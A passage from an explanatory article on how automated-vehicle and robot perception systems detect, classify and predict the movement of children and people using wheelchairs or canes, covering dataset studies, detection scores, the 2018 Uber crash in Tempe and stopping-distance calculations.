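Brandão also suggested that children are harder to detect because they run, play and bend down, so their outlines vary more than those of adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested the effect of posture in a far larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Their images came with the positions of 17 joints for each person, which software used to work out whether the legs were together or apart, whether an elbow was bent, and which way the body faced. They ran eight detectors on the images, including three versions of YOLOv12, a 2025 design.

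The measure was the *equal opportunity difference*, the miss rate of the less common group minus that of the more common one. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. It was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually are, than for people seen from behind.

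The detectors found people more easily when their legs were separated and their knees bent, as a running child's are, so unusual posture may not explain why children are hard to detect. The detectors also did not always do worst on rarer groups. They missed people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Side and back views were about equally common, at 31% and 30%, but their miss rates differed by 6 points.

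Khoshkdahan and colleagues then repeated every posture comparison using only people at least 110 pixels tall. All the differences kept their direction and most changed by about a point or less, so image size does not explain them. Neither of the two age studies made this check. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not make it for children because their data has no age labels, so it is still missing for YOLOv12.

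With nearly 200,000 people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the team also calculated an effect size, Cohen's *h*:

h = 2 × (arcsin √a − arcsin √b)

where *a* and *b* are the two miss rates. It gives more weight to a difference between rates near zero, where a few points can mean several times as many misses. The average effect of leg position was 0.16. Applied to Li and colleagues' figures, the formula gives 0.33 for the age gap of PRNet and 0.61 for that of Faster R-CNN. Age, with all that comes with it, makes a much larger difference than stance does.

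Detectors also miss people much more often when their legs are hidden. When something covered an ankle, knee or hip, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for part of the head. A parked car typically hides the legs, and it hides more of a child. The result also raises concern about wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and may be partly behind the chair, but the study did not label wheelchair users and so did not measure how often detectors miss them.

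Few researchers have measured how often detectors miss wheelchair users because, as Liu and colleagues point out, few datasets label them. Even the roughly 60 in the audit by Fernández Llorca and colleagues would be too few for a precise estimate. If a detector missed 30% of them, the margin of error would be 12 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a substantial gap. Research on bias in automated vehicles is sparse in general. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) mentions only "a few studies", including Brandão's.

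### From one image to an encounter

All these tests score single images, whereas a vehicle sees a person many times as it approaches. Suppose a detector misses a child in 40% of frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the child in ten frames running would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. At ten frames a second, the vehicle would almost certainly find the child within a second.

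But the misses are not independent. A child who is hard to detect because of a dark coat, a parked car or a low sun is usually still hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Imagine that one child in five is difficult and goes undetected in 95% of frames, while the detector misses the others in 26% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 40%, but the chance of missing a child throughout ten frames is now

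0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.26¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 1 in 8. The same published miss rate is compatible with both answers, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand. To tell them apart, researchers need video in which they can follow each child from frame to frame.

Brandão notes that a moving vehicle also gets more chances to detect a person as it draws closer, and that the person appears larger in the image. At 30 km/h the vehicle covers 8.3 metres in a second, so a child who is too small to detect at 40 metres may be easy to detect at 20. The first reliable detection must come while the vehicle still has room to stop. A plain miss rate gives a distant miss the same weight as one just in front of the bumper. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes replacing this rate with measures that sort errors by type and focus on the pedestrians who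 matter most for safety.

### Whether commercial vehicles have the same gap

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in the King's College London announcement that manufacturers' detection software almost certainly has the same biases as the open-source systems in the study. Manufacturers keep their software secret, Zhang said, but they usually build it on those systems.

The measured gap may not carry over to companies' own systems. A company can train on its own recordings, which may contain many more children than the public datasets do, and its software follows people through video. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's also combine cameras with lidar and radar. If a camera detector misses 40% of children, a lidar detector misses 20%, and the two fail independently, together they miss 8%. But a parked van blocks both sensors, and a small body returns few laser points. In the worst case,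 the camera misses every child the lidar misses, and the combined figure stays at 20%. Brandão cited lidar as a limit on his own results, but added that lidar data can be biased too.

Zhang's argument probably holds for the direction of the age gap in commercial camera detectors, whoever trained them, because any camera records a child with fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. This matters most for vehicles and small robots that rely on cameras alone. The tests don't support applying the 20-point gap, or a miss rate of 44%, to a driverless taxi. The argument has also lost its support on skin tone, because the revised results no longer include an average gap in the open-source detectors that manufacturers could inherit.

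## Recognising children, strollers and mobility aids as such

If a detector finds a seven-year-old girl but labels her "adult", the vehicle can still brake for her because she is on its list of objects. The wrong label does harm only if later stages treat children and adults differently.

### What the label is for

There are good reasons for vehicles and robots to treat children and people who use mobility aids differently from other pedestrians. In *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian argue that a child of five or six behaves unpredictably even beside an adult, so a vehicle should identify the child early and control its speed. *X World* gives the example of blind pedestrians, who may take longer at a crossing because they explore it with a cane. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez,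 Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to adapt its speed and path when guiding a patient with a walking frame to a treatment room.

The opposing view is that a machine should be careful around everyone, however it labels them. Labels can be wrong, and if a vehicle leaves less room for adults than for children, every child labelled "adult" gets the smaller margin. Many people who need extra time, including deaf pedestrians, also carry nothing that would let a camera distinguish them from anyone else.

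A car that treated everyone as a child would slow for anyone who could reach its lane at a run, which means nearly everyone on a city pavement. A running child covers more than twice as much ground as a walking adult in the same time. One compromise is to use labels only to add caution. The vehicle keeps a margin that is safe for an unidentified person and widens it when the detector reports a child or a wheelchair. A child labelled "adult" then gets only the basic margin, and how much that matters depends on how wide that margin is.

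### Retraining a lidar detector on every class

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) tested how well standard detectors recognise both rare and common objects. The researchers retrained the detectors on 18 nuScenes classes and compared classes with more than 50,000 labels to those with fewer than 5,000. The rare classes are children, strollers, police officers, personal mobility devices, emergency vehicles and debris. The 18 classes do not include wheelchairs, although nuScenes has more boxes for them than for personal mobility devices. Ma and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, have since extended the work and now compare detectors published as recently as 2026.

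The starting point was CenterPoint, a lidar detector that maps where the centres of objects in each class are likely to be. After retraining, it scored an average precision (AP) of 81.2 on adults and 0.1 each on children and strollers.

Part of the problem was how CenterPoint handles overlapping boxes. It groups classes of similar shape, and one group held adults, children, construction workers, police officers and traffic cones. When two boxes from the same group overlap, it keeps the one with the higher confidence and deletes the other. Rare classes tend to get lower confidence, so it often keeps an "adult" box and deletes a "child" box around the same person. Ma and colleagues removed the groups, so that CenterPoint compared overlapping boxes only within the same class. This raised the stroller score to 4.3, but the child score stayed at 0.1.

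They then added *hierarchical training*. The nuScenes labels form a tree, in which "child" and "adult" are branches of "pedestrian". Each child in the training data now served as an example of "child", of "pedestrian" and of "object". The network decides yes or no for each label separately, so the same object can be labelled both "pedestrian" and "child", and rare and common classes share more of what the network learns. The score for strollers rose to 8.7, but the score for children was still 0.1.

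At test time the method ignores the broader labels. It would be better for a vehicle to use them, because a confident "pedestrian" label is enough reason to brake, even when the network cannot tell a child from an adult.

### Partial credit

A score of 0.1 on children could mean that CenterPoint missed them or that it labelled them as something else. Peri and colleagues devised a more lenient version of AP to help distinguish these errors. Standard AP counts a "child" box around an adult as a false alarm, but the lenient version ignores it because "child" and "adult" belong to the same branch of the tree. An "adult" box around a child also no longer lowers the adult score. An even more lenient version doesn't penalise confusion between any two classes.

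As both papers define it, this rule gives no credit in the child score when the detector labels a child "adult", although both describe it as partial credit for such mistakes. The child still has no "child" box, so the child score counts her as missed. CenterPoint's child score stays at 0.1 in both forgiving versions, and would even if the detector had found every child and labelled each one "adult".

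### Letting the camera name the object

Lidar returns from a small object are often too sparse to show what it is. Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to pick out strollers in lidar data. A camera shows a stroller clearly but gives a poor estimate of its position. The team therefore ran a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and merged their outputs, an approach called *late fusion*. It works as follows:

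1. The method projects each lidar box onto the camera image.
2. If a projected box and a camera box overlap enough, the method treats them as the same object.
3. If their labels differ, it keeps the position from the lidar and the label from the camera.
4. If their labels agree, it combines the two confidence scores.
5. It multiplies the confidence of unmatched lidar boxes by 0.4 and discards unmatched camera boxes.

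To combine the scores, Ma and colleagues assume that, for a given class of object, the errors of the two detectors are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

p(child | both) ∝ p(child | camera) × p(child | lidar) / p(child)

Suppose that 1% of pedestrians are children, the camera detector gives a 50% probability that a figure is a child, and the lidar detector gives 20%. The formula yields 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 10 for "child" and 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.99 = 0.4 for "not a child", so the combined probability is 10 / 10.4, or 96%. The lidar's 20% counts strongly in favour of "child", even though it is below 50%, because it is 20 times the share of children among pedestrians. In practice, the team used the value of p(child) that gave the best AP rather than the true share.

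| Detector | Adult | Child | Stroller | Average of six rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, retrained | 81.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| without class groups | 86.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| with hierarchical training | 86.9 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| with late fusion | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 29.2 |
| CMT (one network for both sensors) | 87.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

The comparison with CMT shows that having a camera is not enough to detect rare classes well. CMT also combines camera and lidar, but in a single network that must be trained on paired recordings from both sensors. CCF, a similar detector from 2026, scores 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. With late fusion, the camera detector can learn from any labelled photographs. Extra training images raised the rare-class average from 16.9 to 23.5, and two refinements to how the method combines scores then raised it to 29.2.

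The number of training examples seems to matter for naming rare objects. CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on rare classes in Argoverse 2, against 3.5 in nuScenes, and Ma and colleagues think this is because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different classes and sensors. Repeating the same few examples has less effect. An earlier method that pasted copies of rare objects into other scenes helped with bicycles, which have a moderate number of labels, but not much with strollers.

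The experiments also indicate that CenterPoint failed on the rare classes mostly by misnaming objects rather than missing them. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the annotators' own boxes and labels, the average AP for rare classes rose to 73.6. Late fusion can rename or downgrade a lidar box but cannot create one, and AP cannot exceed the share of objects found. The lidar detector must therefore have located about three-quarters of the rare objects or more, averaged over the six classes. The figure for children alone could be higher or lower.

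Late fusion discards any camera box without a lidar match, a weakness that AP does not reveal. It dropped some heavily hidden cars that the camera detector had found, and it would drop a child behind a parked car in the same way. A vehicle could instead slow down for unmatched camera boxes, but this would cause more false alarms. The method also takes about 0.36 seconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 30 km/h travels 3 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues say such methods need further optimisation before they can run in real time.

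### Why children stay harder than strollers

With late fusion, the child score was 37.0 within 30 metres of the vehicle and 1.5 beyond that. The stroller score hardly changed, at 42.0 and 40.5. A car needs about 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, so at that speed or above, the label "child" would usually come too late to make the car start braking sooner.

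Ma and colleagues suggest that the child score is low because a small child near the camera looks similar in an image to a tall adult further away. For example, a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres appears about as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 28 metres. A stroller has a distinctive shape, which helps to identify it at any distance.

A vehicle with lidar can measure the distance to a person and, in principle, calculate that the person is 1.2 metres tall. Late fusion makes little use of this, because it takes the label from a camera detector that works only from the flat image. Adding a height check might help at close range. Further away, a child reflects only a few laser points, which may not extend from head to foot.

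Some of the errors may also be in the labels. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about who is a child, so a detector can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

### Mobility aids seen from a robot

Wheelchair users are too rare in nuScenes for a similar study, so researchers have built separate datasets of people with mobility aids. These datasets differ a good deal in what researchers can use them to test.

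| Dataset | Images | Source | What the labels distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg | over 17,000 | robot in a hospital and a university | five groups, four of them with mobility aids |
| X-World | 72,000 synthetic, 383 real | driving simulator, online videos | wheelchair users, cane users, others |
| BGVP | 2,000 | web | disability, child, elderly, others |
| PMMA | about 28,000 | camera on a pole in a car park | nine categories |
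| WCID | 467 | web | manual and powered wheelchairs |

Vasquez and colleagues recorded the Freiburg dataset with a camera mounted one metre above the floor on a small robot. To protect patients' privacy, their detector used only depth images, which record the distance to each point but not colour. It sorted people into pedestrians, wheelchair users, wheelchair users with someone pushing them, people on crutches and people with walking frames. The mean average precision was 65, ranging from 39.5 to 89.6 across classes. People with mobility aids were not rare in this dataset. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) lists 8,371 pedestrians and 7,649 people with walking frames.

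The robot combines detections from successive frames to decide which aid someone is using. For each person, it keeps a probability for every category and updates it with each new detection, using error rates that the team measured on separate test images. Suppose the detector outputs "crutches" in 60% of frames that show someone on crutches and in 10% of frames that show someone without an aid. If the errors are independent, each "crutches" output multiplies the odds of crutches by six. The method also allows for real changes, such as a patient swapping crutches for a wheelchair after physiotherapy. In one example, a person on crutches passed behind someone else, and the robot's estimate drifted towards "pedestrian" even though it was still tracking the person on crutches. A robot that gives people on crutches more room should therefore wait before reducing that room when its estimate changes.

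An earlier system, *DROW* (2016), detected wheelchairs and walkers with a laser scanner that measures distances in a single horizontal plane. Its training data contained many more wheelchairs than walkers, and it often misclassified walkers as wheelchairs. But it located both accurately when it detected them. Similarly, the detector usually found objects from the rare classes in nuScenes but labelled them as more common ones.

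### Do ordinary detectors miss wheelchair users?

For collision avoidance, it matters more whether a pedestrian detector with no wheelchair label finds wheelchair users at all. *X World* comes closest to testing this. Its team selected 383 street images from 80 online videos, mostly on YouTube. The images show 1,494 pedestrians, including 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users. The team ran Mask R-CNN, a common detector that also traces each person's outline, on these images and calculated AP from the outlines.

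| Training data | Pedestrians without an aid | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes (driving images) | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |

The version trained on driving images did far worse on wheelchair users, which is worrying for automated vehicles. Scores were highest for cane users, probably because most of them were alone in the middle of the picture.

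These scores count poor outlines as well as missed people. A detector loses credit if it finds the man in the wheelchair but includes part of the chair in his outline, or leaves out a leg that the chair partly hides. How much of the gap comes from each kind of error is unknown, but both occur. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) shows examples from a widely used model that estimates the positions of people's joints. In one image the model put a wheelchair user's shin on a wheel, and in another it failed to detect a wheelchair dancer.

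Researchers could use the images that *X World* used to calculate how often ordinary detectors miss wheelchair users. With 264 wheelchair users and a miss rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a large gap. Argoverse 2 has thousands of wheelchair boxes and would allow the same test with lidar. None of the studies described here reports this miss rate.

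The simulated part of X-World shows how much it might help to train on more examples of people with mobility aids. It uses 28 models of wheelchairs and canes, built in the Carla driving simulator, and its images contain 18,803 wheelchair users, about 8% of all the pedestrians. Before training on these images, the COCO version of Mask R-CNN scored 8.9 on simulated wheelchair users and 30.2 on pedestrians without an aid. After training, it scored 31.3 on wheelchair users, still only about half its score of 62.8 on pedestrians without an aid.

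The detector also did worse on wheelchair designs it had not seen. When the team trained it to label wheelchair users separately, it scored 38.0 on them if the designs had appeared in training and 26.0 if they had not. Its score on pedestrians without an aid stayed at about 64. Real wheelchairs vary far more than a few dozen digital models, so a dataset could contain many wheelchair users and still leave out many wheelchair designs.

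Canes themselves were almost undetectable, with an AP below 1 in simulation even after training. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023), a project summary, reports that the best entry in a later competition reached 8%. It also presents scores of 66.1% for people without an aid and 30.0% for wheelchair users as a failure of current models. These scores match one of the X-World simulation results, so they are not an independent finding.

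### When the disability class scores highest

Sharma and colleagues got a very different result. For the Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset (BGVP), they collected 2,000 web images, mostly of traffic scenes, and sorted the people in them into four classes. They trained five detectors on 1,405 of the images, and all five scored highest on the disability class, which covers people with wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches or canes.

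| Class | Labelled people | Mean AP of the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| With disability | 942 | 64 |
| Children without disability | 1,646 | 53 |
| Non-vulnerable | 2,529 | 42 |
| Elderly without disability | 815 | 41 |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that this class is easier to recognise because wheelchairs and canes have regular shapes. The result is also evidence against a simple link between rarity and poor detection, because the largest class scored almost as low as the smallest.

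The test set has only 196 images. If people with disabilities are spread evenly through the dataset, the test set includes about 90 of them. That is too few to rank the detectors with confidence, but a 22-point lead over non-vulnerable pedestrians is probably not due to chance.

The disability class may lead because it is easier to define, since few people are borderline cases of wheelchair use. The scores don't show that its members are easier to find, because a detector must also put each person in the right class. The first author decided by eye who looked 50 or older and therefore counted as elderly. If a detector finds a woman of 52 but labels her "non-vulnerable", it loses credit in both classes, although a vehicle could brake for her just as well.

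The detectors also trained on images from the same source as the test images, and 16% of the people in the dataset had a disability. The team left people unlabelled if they were too small to identify, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors find distant wheelchair users. A vehicle's detector must find wheelchair users at 40 metres and may have trained on very few of them. The BGVP and X-World results are therefore compatible. A detector can learn to recognise wheelchairs easily from a good number of clear examples, but it handles wheelchair users badly without such examples.

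Results on PMMA, a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, also suggest that wheelchairs are easy for detectors to learn. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on it, and all of them scored higher on people in self-propelled wheelchairs than on pedestrians without an aid. The best detector, YOLOX, scored 72.2 on the wheelchair users and 44.1 on the pedestrians without an aid. Cane users were the hardest category for six detectors and the second hardest for the seventh, with scores between 4.7 and 14.0. The detectors often confused them with pedestrians without an aid. A cane is thin and easy to miss in an image, so the regular-shape explanation seems to fit wheelchairs much better than canes.

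Liu and colleagues' test was easier than detecting people on a street. They filmed everything in one car park on one day, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, so a detector could do well by learning what those seven objects look like. The camera was also four metres up a pole, where parked cars hide less of a person than they would from a camera on a vehicle.

Tracking people was harder than detecting them. In one of the two test videos, annotators marked 35 tracks, but the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451. Each time the tracker gives someone a new identity, it loses the history it uses to calculate their speed.

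### Students in place of wheelchair users

The graduate students who acted in PMMA took turns using the wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The equipment is real, so what a detector learns about a wheelchair's shape probably carries over to the same type of chair with a regular user in it.

Posture and movement are less likely to carry over from students to regular users. A student in a wheelchair for the first time does not push, turn or brake like someone who has used one for 20 years. Students also don't reproduce how a person with weak arms slows down on a slope, or how someone with a tremor holds a cane. Many regular users have custom seats, head supports, bags or blankets that change their outline. Testing on PMMA can't show how well detectors and trackers handle these differences. A prediction model trained on its tracks would learn how students imagine wheelchair users move.

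Huang and colleagues are also concerned about simulating disability, for example by blindfolding sighted volunteers. They explain that researchers use substitutes because travelling to a laboratory can be difficult for disabled people, a wheelchair may not fit easily among motion-capture equipment, and some poses could be dangerous. They instead took recorded and computer-generated human movements, fixed the legs to a virtual wheelchair, and had human evaluators review the results. However, the virtual people all have four limbs, and the team acknowledges that representing amputees would take more than deleting a leg from the model.

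The Wheelchair Configuration Image Dataset (WCID), which Ahmed and colleagues published in 2026, takes its images from the web instead. It is meant to help an automated vehicle prepare for a passenger, since powered wheelchairs are heavier and take up more room than manual ones. The team trained four models on 4,362 other images and used WCID only for evaluation. When dividing the images, they tried to keep pictures of the same wheelchair or from the same uploader together, so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising a particular chair.

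On the 194 test images, the best model told manual from powered wheelchairs correctly 92% of the time. It identified 95% of the manual chairs but only 84% of the powered ones, of which there were fewer. Calling every chair "manual" would have been right 76% of the time, and the weakest of the four models did no better than that. When the best model was allowed to skip the 30% of images it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. A vehicle at the kerb can ask a person to confirm when it is unsure, but a vehicle approaching a crossing has no time to ask.

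Strong blur reduced the best model's average score across powered and manual wheelchairs from 89 to 60 out of 100. Distance also obscures fine details such as spokes and joysticks, so a vehicle may not be able to tell the two types apart until it is close.

Ahmed and colleagues also left out 75 images from PMMA because their annotators judged the wheelchairs to be powered, although PMMA categorises them as self-propelled. They excluded another 116 candidate images for showing children. WCID therefore cannot be used to test whether a model recognises a wheelchair with a child in it, even though such a child belongs to two rare groups at once.

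## Predicting unusual movement and choosing a safe response

After detecting someone, a vehicle still has to estimate where that person will be when it reaches them. According to industry data cited in *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026), in a disproportionate share of automated test vehicles' incidents with pedestrians, the vehicle had detected the person but misjudged whether they would cross.

### How a predictor works and how researchers score it

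A trajectory predictor estimates a person's future positions from their recent positions and some context, such as the road layout and nearby traffic. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) describes a small predictor built from drone recordings of an intersection in Aachen, Germany. It uses 1.6 seconds of a pedestrian's movement to predict the next 2.4 seconds. For context, it uses the crossing zones around the pedestrian and the *time to collision* with nearby vehicles, meaning the time until impact if the pedestrian and the vehicle keep their present speed and direction.

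Researchers usually report two scores. The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over all the predicted moments. The *final displacement error* (FDE) is that distance at the last predicted moment. In the earlier example, a model predicts that a girl will walk at 1.3 metres per second, but she runs at 3. The errors at 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds are 1.4, 2.7 and 4.1 metres, so the ADE is 2.7 metres and the FDE is 4.1 metres.

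Many predictors output several paths, each with a probability, and researchers often score only the path closest to what happened. Avineri and colleagues relay the objection that this score ignores any unrealistic paths the model also produced. The score also ignores the probability given to each path, so it can make a model look better at protecting children than it is. Suppose one of 20 predicted paths has a child running into the road, and the child does so. The model scores well even if it gave that path a probability of 1%, but a planner that ignores unlikely paths would not have braked for it.

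### What an average error hides

Imagine a test on 1,000 pedestrians, ten of whom use wheelchairs. Predictor A has a final error of 0.4 metres for the walkers and 4 metres for the wheelchair users. Predictor B manages 0.35 metres for the walkers but is 6 metres off for the wheelchair users. The averages are

A: (990 × 0.4 + 10 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.44 metres

B: (990 × 0.35 + 10 × 6) / 1,000 = 0.41 metres

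B wins, although its error for wheelchair users is half as large again.

Avineri and colleagues therefore also counted the errors above one metre. They changed the training to penalise large errors more heavily and then added the context information. Together, these changes lowered the mean ADE by 12%, from 0.210 to 0.184 metres. The number of cases with an ADE above one metre fell by about 57%, a much larger improvement that the mean alone would not have shown.

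The one-metre count doesn't show which pedestrians the large errors involved, because the recordings give each road user's position, speed, size and class, but not a pedestrian's age or mobility aid. No study described here reports displacement error separately for children or wheelchair users. Researchers could calculate it from nuScenes or Argoverse 2, whose labels track each person from frame to frame, but the nuScenes result for wheelchair users might be based on little more than a dozen people.

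Prediction errors on a moving vehicle would probably also be larger than the published ones. A drone records the street from above, so few things block its view, and the positions it records are accurate to about 10 centimetres. Abdel Madjid and colleagues summarise a survey that lists the assumption of a perfect detector and tracker as a gap in pedestrian prediction research. That assumption would harm children most, because detectors miss them more often.

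### How children and wheelchair users move

Pu and colleagues summarise earlier studies of people crossing roads, which found that children behave less predictably than adults and accept shorter gaps in traffic, and that older people walk more slowly and take longer to decide. Crossing a 10-metre road takes 7.7 seconds at 1.3 metres per second and 12.5 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. A predictor that assumes everyone walks at the average speed will therefore expect the slower person to be clear of the road almost five seconds too early.

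A wheelchair user gives a prediction system different cues from someone walking. The system can't use a first step to detect a start or a stride to estimate speed. A slope can speed the chair up without any visible effort by the user. The user can turn almost on the spot but can't step sideways out of the way.

Some wheelchair users also move in ways that few others do. In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes Adam, a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder, and follows a path that can seem erratic. People misread his movements too, and well-meaning strangers at intersections have grabbed his chair, turned it round and pushed him back onto the pavement.

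A predictor that uses only past positions, like the simplest of Avineri and colleagues' models, can extend Adam's path like anyone else's because it has no information about which way he faces. A predictor built on the assumption that people travel in the direction their body faces will predict the wrong direction for him. At 1.5 metres per second, he would be 3 metres behind his starting point after two seconds, while the predicted position would be 3 metres in front of it, an error of 6 metres. Adding body posture to a predictor can therefore improve its average accuracy while making its predictions for him worse.

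### The test with a backwards-rolling wheelchair

Adam moves like the person in a well-known test usually attributed to Jutta Treviranus, who works on inclusive design at OCAD University in Canada. In the 2017 article, she only expects that machines will understand Adam no better than strangers do, but two second-hand accounts describe an actual test.

Moura (2022) reports in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* that a researcher showed a model images of a friend who propels herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and output a decision to proceed through the intersection, where the vehicle would have hit her. *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a short 2023 study note from 1cademy, reports that later models trained to recognise people in wheelchairs would also have run her over, with "greater confidence".

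The evidence for this is thin, and Moura calls it anecdotal. In telling the story, both accounts refer only to "a researcher", and neither identifies the models, the training data or the number of images. Moura's friend is a woman and Adam is a man, so they may be different people. Without the models' outputs, it's unclear what went wrong. Not recognising her as a person is a perception failure, but greater confidence after training on wheelchairs would suggest a prediction failure, in which the model recognised the chair but expected it to roll the other way.

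That sequel is plausible even though nobody can check it from these accounts. Suppose a model has seen *n* wheelchair users, all rolling forwards. A standard estimate of the chance that the next one rolls backwards, Laplace's rule of succession, is

1 / (n + 2)

After ten examples the estimate is 8%, and after 1,000 it is 0.1%. Neural networks don't apply this formula, but training on many similar examples tends to have a similar effect. More images of wheelchair users would make such a model better at detecting them, but also more confident in its wrong predictions about Adam, unless some of the images showed people who move as he does.

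### How Uber's software lost a pedestrian's path in 2018

In the best-documented prediction failure, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline from the car's data.

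| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
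| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software mispredicted her path because of how it used the class it assigned her. For each object, it combined past positions with a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore had no record of her moving sideways and either treated her as stationary or assumed that she was travelling along the lane like traffic. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved more than 3 metres across the road, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact.

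The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from someone's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and counted them as obstacles only if they were already in the car's path.

A correct prediction could have saved her even if it had come quite late. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and it could have stopped in about 43 metres with the reaction time and braking assumed in earlier examples.

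The crash combined a prediction failure with too little caution. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in, but the software did not warn the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so by design it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually instead of braking fully. It hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

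The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator being distracted by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor handling of risk, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking when its software was driving.

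Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and stopped the car in time. That version also included improvements to detection, so the result doesn't show how much keeping past positions helped.

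That software is no longer in use, but the same mechanism could affect anyone whose outline fits none of a system's classes well. A system that worked the same way would discard a wheelchair user's past positions whenever their label switched between "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "other". A tracker that keeps giving someone a new identity also loses their past positions, even if their class stays the same. Such identity changes happened repeatedly in Liu and colleagues' videos of people with mobility aids. In Tempe, the label determined whether the car expected the woman to be in its path, which counts against the view, raised in an earlier section, that a wrong label is harmless if the vehicle brakes for everyone.

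### Slowing down before anyone moves

No predictor can extract a path from a child who is standing still. The vehicle can only choose a speed and a clearance that leave room for her to run. Suppose she stands a distance *d* from the car's path and runs towards it at speed *u*. She arrives after *d/u* seconds. The car, with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, needs a distance of *vt + v²/2a* to stop. If it covers at least that distance before she arrives, then a car too close to stop will have reached the crossing point first, and its front cannot hit her, though she could still run into its side. The highest speed that satisfies this is

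v = 2a × (d/u − t)

With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limits are as follows.

| Distance from the car's path | Adult stepping out at 1.3 m/s | Child running out at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 12 km/h | no safe speed |
| 2 m | 45 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 78 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 4 m | 111 km/h | 36 km/h |

The calculation assumes that both reach full speed instantly, so its limits are cautious. Moving over by one metre raises the limit for the child by about 14 km/h. If the car has no room to move over, it has to slow down or judge who is likely to step out.

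Many systems wait for more evidence than this. Pu and colleagues describe designs that trigger emergency braking when the time to collision falls below 1.5 to 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, but it needs 23 metres to stop with the same reaction time and braking. While the child stands at the kerb, the car and child are not on a collision course, so the system has no time to collision to measure.

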